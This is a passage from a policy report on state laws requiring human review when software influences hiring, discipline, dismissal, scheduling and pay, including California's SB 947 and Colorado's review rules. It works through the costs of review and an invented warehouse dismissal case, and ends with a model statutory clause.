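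Its definition of an automated decision system may exclude more, because the software must assist or replace "human discretionary decisionmaking". California uses the same phrase in the law under which its state agencies reported no high-risk systems. An employer that dismisses anyone who collects eight attendance points could argue that its rule leaves no discretion for software to replace.

### Proving and punishing a violation of SB 947

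An employee will rarely know how much a manager relied on a score, so SB 947 shifts the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. Like Colorado's presumption of material influence, this gives employers a strong reason to keep records.

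The clause appears to contain a drafting mistake. It omits termination and applies to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the legislature had removed deactivation from the main duties. A court would probably treat most dismissals as disciplinary, but an employer that used software to choose whom to lay off might persuade a court that the burden does not shift.

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. As introduced, the bill would also have let workers sue, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026), but the final text does not. Employees may still be able to sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets them seek many labour law penalties on the state's behalf. SB 947 does not rule this out.

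The penalty is $500 per violation. If each dismissal counts as one violation, an employer that dismissed 40 people without any human check would owe $20,000, the same as Colorado's maximum penalty for a single violation. The commissioner's power to order temporary relief may matter more, because it includes orders to "maintain the status quo" during an investigation, which might keep an employee in the job until the commissioner decides.

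### What unions and employers argued

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, argued in a joint letter with groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation that employers already let software make decisions that should belong to people. The letter cites a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a careers website, in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and 20% of those managers, or about 12% of all managers, let it decide without human input. A careers website's poll is weak evidence for the exact figure, but even a much lower share would affect many workers.

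The unions also pointed to Amazon warehouses, where they said algorithmic speed quotas pushed workers to skip bathroom breaks. This is a serious complaint, but SB 947 would do little about it, because a reviewer can easily confirm that a worker missed a quota even if the quota is unreasonable. The solution is to limit the quotas.

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce accepted that dismissing people "solely based on automated tools" was a real concern. They argued that SB 947 was not tailored to that concern, because it regulated low-risk software, covered businesses of every size and would expose small employers to expensive lawsuits. They also said the bill could discourage companies from developing tools that reduce bias in decisions.

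The final text addresses some of these objections. It no longer covers contractors or requires an independent investigation, it drops most of the disclosure requirements, and it lets employers use software for almost anything short of discipline. But it does not exempt small employers. A café owner whose scheduling app flags an employee as unreliable has the same duties as a national chain, without a personnel department to carry them out. However, the owner probably knows the employee and can check the facts in a few minutes.

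The employers' point about bias also has some merit. A supervisor may be more prejudiced than the software, and SB 947 puts no check on a supervisor who decides without software. This is a poor reason to leave a software score unchecked, though it does support giving workers better protection against unfair dismissal in general.

Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the Chamber, citing compliance costs and penalties, still opposed the bill when Newsom signed it. Political pressure probably helped the bill too. Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026) reports that union leaders had warned Newsom that his decisions on eight AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, though he signed only some of the bills.

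### Other states' laws and bills

Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring and dismissal, but it does not require human review. Connecticut's 2026 law requires employers to disclose in layoff notices whether AI was involved, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. California passed a similar requirement, SB 951, alongside SB 947. These disclosure requirements do not make anyone review the layoffs.

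Legislators elsewhere have proposed rules closer to SB 947. New York's BOSS Act and Massachusetts's FAIR Act would stop employers from leaving decisions such as dismissal to software alone and, unlike SB 947, would also cover hiring. When California's legislature approved SB 947 at the end of August 2026, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) said the bill would be the first such law in the nation, which implies that no comparable bill had passed by then.

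Washington's HB 1622, which the state House passed in 2025, concerned public employers' duty to bargain with unions over their use of AI. A union could use such a duty to negotiate a right to human review and adapt the review to the job in a way that a statute cannot, but workers without a union would gain nothing.

### New York's protections for public employees

As enacted in December 2024, New York's LOADinG Act barred state agencies from using automated systems to eliminate employees' positions, cut their hours or pay, or override their rights under existing union agreements.

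The amendments of February 2025 removed the act's human-review duty but put these protections for employees into the state's Civil Service Law. The protections appear to remain in force, because the repeal of February 2026 applied to a second law, enacted in December 2025.

These protections help human review only indirectly. An agency that cannot replace its caseworkers will still have people who know how to judge a claim, but it does not have to ask them to check the software. The protections also do not give a state employee a review if software recommends disciplining them.

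California has adopted similar protections for particular jobs. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes new laws that stop administrators from replacing California State University faculty with AI and require public school employees to be human. Another law keeps licensed health workers in charge of decisions in clinical settings. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant that the laws were a "breakthrough moment" but that there was "much more to be done".

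### Workplace duties by form of human involvement

The table leaves out laws that only require notice or only protect jobs. No enacted rule in the table requires a person to read a job application before the employer rejects it, or requires an independent reviewer before a dismissal.

| Form | Enacted | Proposed but not enacted | Main gaps in the enacted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory human decision | California SB 947, from July 2027: a person must corroborate discipline or dismissal that rests primarily on software | SB 7; earlier versions of SB 947; New York's BOSS Act; Massachusetts's FAIR Act | Hiring, pay and scheduling; contractors; no training or independence for the reviewer |
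| Review on request | Colorado, from January 2027: hiring, dismissal and pay. California's privacy regulations, from January 2027, if the employer offers an appeal | None of the bills above centres on it | Contractors and most warnings in Colorado; most hiring, work allocation and pay in California |
| Opt-out | California's privacy regulations, from January 2027, if the employer does not offer an appeal | None of the bills above centres on it | Most hiring, work allocation and pay; smaller employers |
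| Agency oversight duty | None written for public employees, though Montana's general rule may cover them | None of the bills above centres on it | Nearly all decisions about public employees |

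## Adapting each model to hiring, discipline and dismissal

Drafters can fill gaps in existing workplace rules by borrowing from the laws on insurance, housing and benefits, but those laws rely on conditions that most workplaces lack. For example, a physician who reviews a denial has a medical standard to apply, and a rejected tenant does not have to keep working for the landlord.

No state has used any of the four forms in the workplace for long enough to produce results. Recommendations about them are therefore inferences from other fields, except where this report names who proposed them.

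### What a reviewer at work lacks

The biggest gap is the lack of a standard for the reviewer to apply. In every state except Montana, an employer can generally dismiss someone for a bad reason or no reason, as long as the reason is not unlawful, such as race. A doctor reviewing a request for a scan asks whether the patient needs it, but a reviewer who finds that a productivity score was wrong has no similar question to answer, because the employer may dismiss the worker anyway.

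Most union contracts require just cause for dismissal, and arbitrators have spent decades working out what that means. In *Enterprise Wire* (1966), the arbitrator Carroll Daugherty reduced the standard to seven questions, including whether the worker knew the rule, whether the employer investigated fairly before acting, whether it treated others the same way and whether the penalty fitted the offence. Montana's Wrongful Discharge from Employment Act (1987) requires good cause once a worker has finished probation. New York City has required just cause at large fast-food chains since 2021, and the employer must give written reasons within five days of a dismissal.

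A state that won't go that far could adopt a narrower rule barring employers from dismissing someone for a reason the reviewer finds false. The employer could still choose among true reasons. But it could avoid the rule by giving no reason, so the statute would have to require a written reason whenever software contributed to the dismissal.

No licensed profession decides dismissals. Human resources certificates are voluntary and don't cover the details of particular jobs, such as how quickly a person can pick items from a high shelf. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft came close to solving this lack of qualified reviewers by requiring them to understand the subject in proportion to the harm at stake. For a dismissal, a statute could require a reviewer who has done or supervised the same kind of work. Arbitrators usually haven't, but they hear witnesses who have, and the union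 and the employer choose the arbitrator together.

The reviewer usually works for the employer, just as a doctor who reviews claims usually works for the insurer. But the doctor has a medical licence to protect and rarely knows the patient's doctors personally, while a workplace reviewer may be friendly with the manager who proposed the dismissal.

Public employment law reviews dismissals in two stages. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that public employees whom the government can dismiss only for cause must hear the evidence against them and have a chance to answer it before they lose their jobs. The employer can hold this first meeting itself, because the Court saw it as "an initial check against mistaken decisions" before a fuller hearing. Most permanent federal employees can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which is separate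 from the agency that dismissed them. A private employer could likewise run the first stage itself if a state labour agency or an arbitrator heard the appeal.

Time matters even more in hiring than in housing. Colorado's deadlines allow up to 75 days between a refusal and the end of a review, and many employers will have filled the job by then. Federal agencies often offer a partial remedy called priority consideration. If an error kept an employee out of the running for a promotion, the agency considers that person ahead of others for the next suitable post. A company that recruits pickers every month could do the same, but one that hires an accountant every five years would have to finish its reviews before making an offer.

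Someone who requests a review while still employed may face retaliation. The August draft barred companies from retaliating against people who use their rights, but a worker would still have to prove that her manager cut her shifts in retaliation. California's SB 497, in force since 2024, presumes retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain complaints, and the employer must then show a legitimate reason. The same presumption would suit requests for human review. Reviewing every case would help more, because workers wouldn't have to request a review.

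### A human decision before dismissal

The clinician laws are the best model for dismissal, demotion and suspension without pay. These decisions are rarer than rejections of job applicants, because an employer cannot dismiss more people than it has hired, and each hire usually means turning many others away. US employers hired 5.4 million people in October 2026, according to federal figures that Staney cites. If each hire involved 20 rejections, employers would have turned down 108 million applications that month. Dismissal is also usually more serious than rejection, because the worker loses an income they already depend on.

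The argument is weaker for discipline as a whole. Software can issue warnings easily, and a warehouse with strict quotas might produce hundreds a week. If someone had to investigate each one, they would soon be signing off on them in bulk, like Cigna's doctors. A statute could require review of a warning only when the worker requests it, but require whoever decides a dismissal to re-examine every warning behind it. A worker who was too afraid to dispute the first warning would then still have it reviewed.

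Mass layoffs also fit badly, because it makes no sense to ask what each person did wrong when the employer is cutting jobs to save money. Employers attributed 20,992 job cuts to AI in November 2026, up from 1,265 in October, according to Challenger figures that Staney cites. The figures don't show whether software also chose who would go. If an employer uses software to rank 800 people and dismisses the bottom 100, the reviewer should check whether the ranking used correct facts and measured something the remaining jobs need. People close to the cut-off deserve the most attention, because a small error in their ranking can change who is dismissed.

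For individual dismissals, the clinician rule needs two changes. First, the decision-maker must hear from the worker before deciding, because a personnel file mostly contains what the employer chose to record, while an insurer's reviewer can read notes by the patient's own doctor. Federal civil service law generally gives an employee 30 days' notice of a dismissal and at least seven days to answer. Seven days would probably be enough for a private employer, which could keep someone it suspects of theft or violence away from work on full pay in the meantime. Second, the decision-maker must read at least one relevant record that the software did not use, an idea from Michigan's rule on weekly wages.

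Employers can fairly object that the rule, like SB 947, would not check a manager who acts on a grudge without using software. It might even encourage such decisions by making software more expensive to use. A partial answer is that software can repeat one mistake across thousands of workers, while a bad manager affects one team. Only a just-cause law covering every dismissal would fully answer the objection.

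Human review should add little work for employers. If software at a large warehouse recommends 120 dismissals a year and a person takes three hours to decide each one, the employer would need 360 hours of staff time, or about nine weeks of full-time work for one person.

### Review on request for job applicants

Suppose an employer receives 20,000 applications, and its software passes 500 to recruiters and rejects the other 19,500. If 5% of the rejected applicants ask for a review and each review takes 30 minutes, the employer will spend about 488 hours on 975 reviews.

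All of these figures are assumptions, and the request rate is the least certain. The table includes the appeal rates from the two kinds of health plan that KFF studied. Its results are for an employer that receives every request at once, has six weeks to finish them, and has reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on them.

| Rejected applicants who ask | Reviews | Hours | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
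| 0.3%, as in HealthCare.gov plans | 59 | 29 | 1 |
| 5% | 975 | 488 | 3 |
| 11.5%, as in Medicare Advantage | 2,243 | 1,121 | 7 |
| 50% | 9,750 | 4,875 | 28 |
| 100%, the same work as a mandatory decision | 19,500 | 9,750 | 55 |

Applicants might request reviews less often than patients, because applying elsewhere is usually easier than arguing. They might also request them far more often, since people who already use AI to send out applications could use it to request reviews. A two-step review would limit the work for employers if many applicants asked. The reviewer could spend five minutes checking whether the applicant meets the advertised requirements, and continue only if the applicant seems to meet them. If a third of the 975 applicants passed that check and each took another 25 minutes, the total would fall to about 217 hours.

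The cost is manageable at moderate request rates, but the benefit may be small. Suppose the software wrongly rejected 10% of the 19,500, or 1,950 people. Suppose also that those who ask for a review are typical of the rest, and that reviewers catch every mistake. The 975 reviews would then add about 98 people to the 500 whom recruiters were already considering. If the employer hires 20 of these people and each has an equal chance, about three of the jobs would go to people who won a review. More than 1,850 others whom the software wrongly rejected would remain rejected.

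Reading a random sample of 300 rejected applications would take 150 hours and would find about 30 mistakes. The employer could then correct the filter and run it again for everyone. Review on request suits hiring better than a mandatory human decision, which would take 9,750 hours, but a statute should combine it with regular random sampling of rejected applications.

No applicant has a right to the job, so the reviewer also needs a narrower question than whether to hire them. The reviewer could ask whether the applicant meets the advertised requirements and should have reached the next stage. Seyfarth, an employment law firm, gives "a decision not to hire" as an example of an adverse outcome in Colorado, but employers often use software earlier, to choose whom to interview. In one of the August draft's examples, software chooses 10 of 87 applicants to interview. If 5% of the other 77 asked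 for a review, the employer would have about four reviews, or two hours' work.

Another of the draft's examples shows how a duty to explain decisions could reduce the number of reviews. Software rejects an applicant after inferring their socioeconomic status from their job history and location, and the employer has to tell the applicant so. Few employers would want to send that explanation, so the duty might lead them to fix the software before anyone asks for a review.

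In the other example, an applicant left out five years of job history. The employer has to say what is missing, but need not accept the missing history until the applicant requests a human review. This creates unnecessary reviews, so the employer should let the applicant complete the form without requesting one.

Recruiters object that review takes time. Staney writes that they have more open jobs and less time for each list of candidates, and that employers bought these tools for speed. A duty to review does use some of the time saved, but if 5% of applicants request review, the employer still avoids 95% of the reading. Employers would also have to write down each job's requirements before anyone could review a rejection against them.

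### Opting out of an automated test

An opt-out works best for a test that the employer could easily replace, such as software that scores recorded interviews. An applicant with a stammer may know beforehand that the software will misjudge her. Federal disability law already entitles her to a reasonable accommodation, but she generally has to reveal the disability to get one. An opt-out would let her avoid the software without giving a reason.

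Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to get an applicant's consent before using AI to analyse a video interview. The law does not require employers to offer an alternative to applicants who refuse, so refusing may end the application. Where California's privacy regulations apply, they protect applicants better because they require an alternative process and, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, a statement that the law prohibits retaliation. A workplace statute should also require the alternative to test the same skills, carry the same weight and finish by the same date.

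Opting out works poorly for monitoring and discipline. Workers with high scores have no reason to opt out, so a manager may assume that anyone who does is slow. Workers would also have to tell the employer that sets their shifts that they are opting out. Colorado's older privacy act gives employees little beyond its rules on biometric data, according to Ogletree Deakins.

An employer could reasonably object to letting workers opt out of productivity scores, on the grounds that it cannot run a warehouse with two ways of measuring the same work. Requiring a human decision before dismissal would protect those workers better anyway. The objection is weak when applicants want to opt out of hiring tests, because employers interviewed people before the software existed.

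### Supervising schedules and pay

Software that sets shifts or pay makes many small decisions, and the harm often shows only in the pattern. An oversight duty like those for government agencies therefore suits it better than human review of each decision. A warehouse with 400 workers issues 20,800 weekly schedules a year, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take nearly 3,500 hours. A reviewer who saw one schedule at a time could still miss that the software was giving parents fewer hours than everyone else.

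Colorado's law excludes routine scheduling, so it leaves out much of this. It covers some differences in pay between similar workers, but only if they are large enough to limit or fundamentally alter someone's access to the job or its pay. If software offers one new worker 40 cents an hour less than another, the law may not apply.

Legislatures and state auditors can supervise an agency, but no equivalent body supervises a private employer, so a statute would have to create one. Washington already requires employers with 11 or more workers on the same shift at one site to have a safety committee that includes members elected by workers. A similar committee could receive quarterly figures on hours, pay and late changes to shifts. The August draft would help with the technical side because it advised developers to include instructions for monitoring a system through combined data on its outputs.

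Federal labour law forbids employers from dominating or supporting a workers' group that deals with them over pay or hours, so the safest course is probably to let such a committee inspect the figures and report problems to the state, but not negotiate.

Some cuts in workers' hours are large enough to need individual review. New York City's fast-food law treats a 15% cut in a worker's hours much like a dismissal. A state could use the same threshold to decide when a person must approve a cut that software proposes.

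The committee would need only the algorithm's results, so packers could serve on it even if, as employers will say, they cannot audit the algorithm itself. People who work the shifts may explain an odd pattern faster than a statistician could. Employers will also say that staffing patterns are commercial secrets, but confidentiality rules could keep the figures from competitors. More seriously, members without a union to protect them may be afraid to report anything, so the state labour agency should also be able to demand the figures directly.

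### A warehouse dismissal under two laws

In an invented example, a warehouse expects its pickers to collect 100 items an hour, and its software divides the items each worker scans by the length of the shift. One worker scans 656 items in an eight-hour shift, or 82 an hour. After she has worked at that rate for four weeks, the software recommends dismissing her. But a supervisor has been sending her to unload trucks for an hour and a half of every shift, and unloading involves no scanning. She picks for six and a half hours, at about 101 items an hour.

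Under a rule based on the clinician laws, the recommendation has no effect until a qualified person decides. The closest equivalents to the evidence California's clinicians must consider are the supervisor's account, the worker's record and what happened on those shifts. Suppose a former picker from another site gets the case and phones the worker, who mentions the trucks. The rota confirms what the worker said, so she keeps her job and loses no pay.

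If the legislature copied the clinician rule without adding a standard for dismissal, the company could still dismiss her the next day for no reason. The narrower rule against false reasons would bar the company from dismissing her for missing the target if that reason were false.

In Colorado, a company can dismiss a worker before a person reviews the automated decision. None of the duties that Argento, Gordon and Wang, of the employment law firm Littler, list for employers requires a person to approve a dismissal beforehand.

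Suppose the company dismisses her on 1 March 2027 and uses all the time the rules allow. She receives the explanation on 31 March and asks for a review the same day. The company confirms her request by 10 April and finishes the review by 15 May. By then, at $20 an hour for a 40-hour week, she has lost about $8,600 in wages. The August draft proposed suspending the dismissal during the review, but this would have avoided most of that loss only if the company suspended it as soon as she asked for the review.

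She may also have to find the mistake herself. She cannot correct the rate of 82, because it is a score. If her data lists eight hours of picking a day, she can have the hours corrected, because they are a fact, and ask the company to decide again. If it lists only her average rate, she may believe she really was too slow. Colorado's law requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, so a good reviewer would still find out about the trucks, but ten weeks later than the former picker did.

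The threat of a penalty may not speed up reviews. Even without the court's pause on enforcement, Colorado's Attorney General plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", according to Crenshaw. A late review would probably not count as one.

Under either law, the reviewer should see:

- the full scan log, including the gaps, as well as the hourly rate
- the rota, and any record of where supervisors sent her
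- reports of broken scanners, conveyor stoppages or missing stock
- time that the company should not count, such as protected leave, without any medical details
- the rates of people who did the same mix of work
- an explanation of how the software counts hours
- her own account

An inspector could test the review by asking the reviewer how many hours a day the worker spent picking. A reviewer who answers "eight" has probably relied on the software's figure. A written reason that only repeats the picking rate would also suggest a token review, as would failing to open the rota or contact the worker. If forty written reasons in a row are identical, the inspector should have someone else decide a few of those cases again.

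### A model clause

A legislature could combine these ideas in one clause. The wording below is a suggestion that no state has enacted.

1. If software materially influences a proposal to dismiss or demote a worker, or to suspend them without pay, the proposal has no effect until a qualified person approves it.
2. That person must know the work and be free to refuse. They must not have made the proposal or report to whoever did.
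3. Before deciding, the person must hear from the worker, read relevant records that the software did not use, and form an independent judgment.
4. The employer must give its reason in writing, and may not rely on a reason that the person finds to be false.
5. If software materially influences the rejection of an applicant, the applicant may ask for a person to read the application. The employer must answer within seven days. If the applicant should have gone forward, the employer must consider them for that job or the next similar one.
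6. An applicant may choose an equivalent test that does not use the software.
7. Every three months, the employer must check how its software affects hours and pay, and show the results to representatives whom the workers elect.
8. The employer must keep a record of each review for three years. If it has no record, the law presumes that no review took place.
9. The employer may not punish anyone for asking for a review or for overruling the software.

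The table's middle column gives the state law behind each part. The changes in the last column are inferences about what the workplace needs, and some draw on city and federal law.

| Part | State law it adapts | What the suggestion changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | California's SB 1120; Colorado's test of material influence | Applies a rule about medical care to jobs |
| 2 | Colorado's definition of human review and its August draft | Replaces a licence with knowledge of the work; a small employer would have to use an outsider |
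| 3 | California's SB 1120 on evidence; Arizona's HB 2175 on independent judgment; Michigan's 2016 law on wage records | Adds a chance for the worker to answer, from *Loudermill* |
| 4 | California's SB 947, which bars the use of outputs that a reviewer finds inaccurate | Covers the employer's stated reason as well as the software's output |
| 5 | Colorado's right to review | Cuts 45 days to seven; adds the next vacancy, from federal priority consideration |
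| 6 | The opt-out in California's privacy regulations | Covers hiring tests, which California mostly exempts |
| 7 | Maryland's HB 820 on quarterly checks; Washington's safety committees | Applies both to hours and pay |
| 8 | Colorado's three-year rule on records | Lists reviews among the records; adds the presumption |
| 9 | Colorado's August draft | Could add the 90-day presumption in California's SB 497 |

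Employers would find it easiest to evade the clause through part 4. A company could write that a worker was "not a good fit", which no reviewer can prove false. A state could let its labour agency reject any reason too vague to check, or it could replace part 4 with Montana's requirement of good cause.
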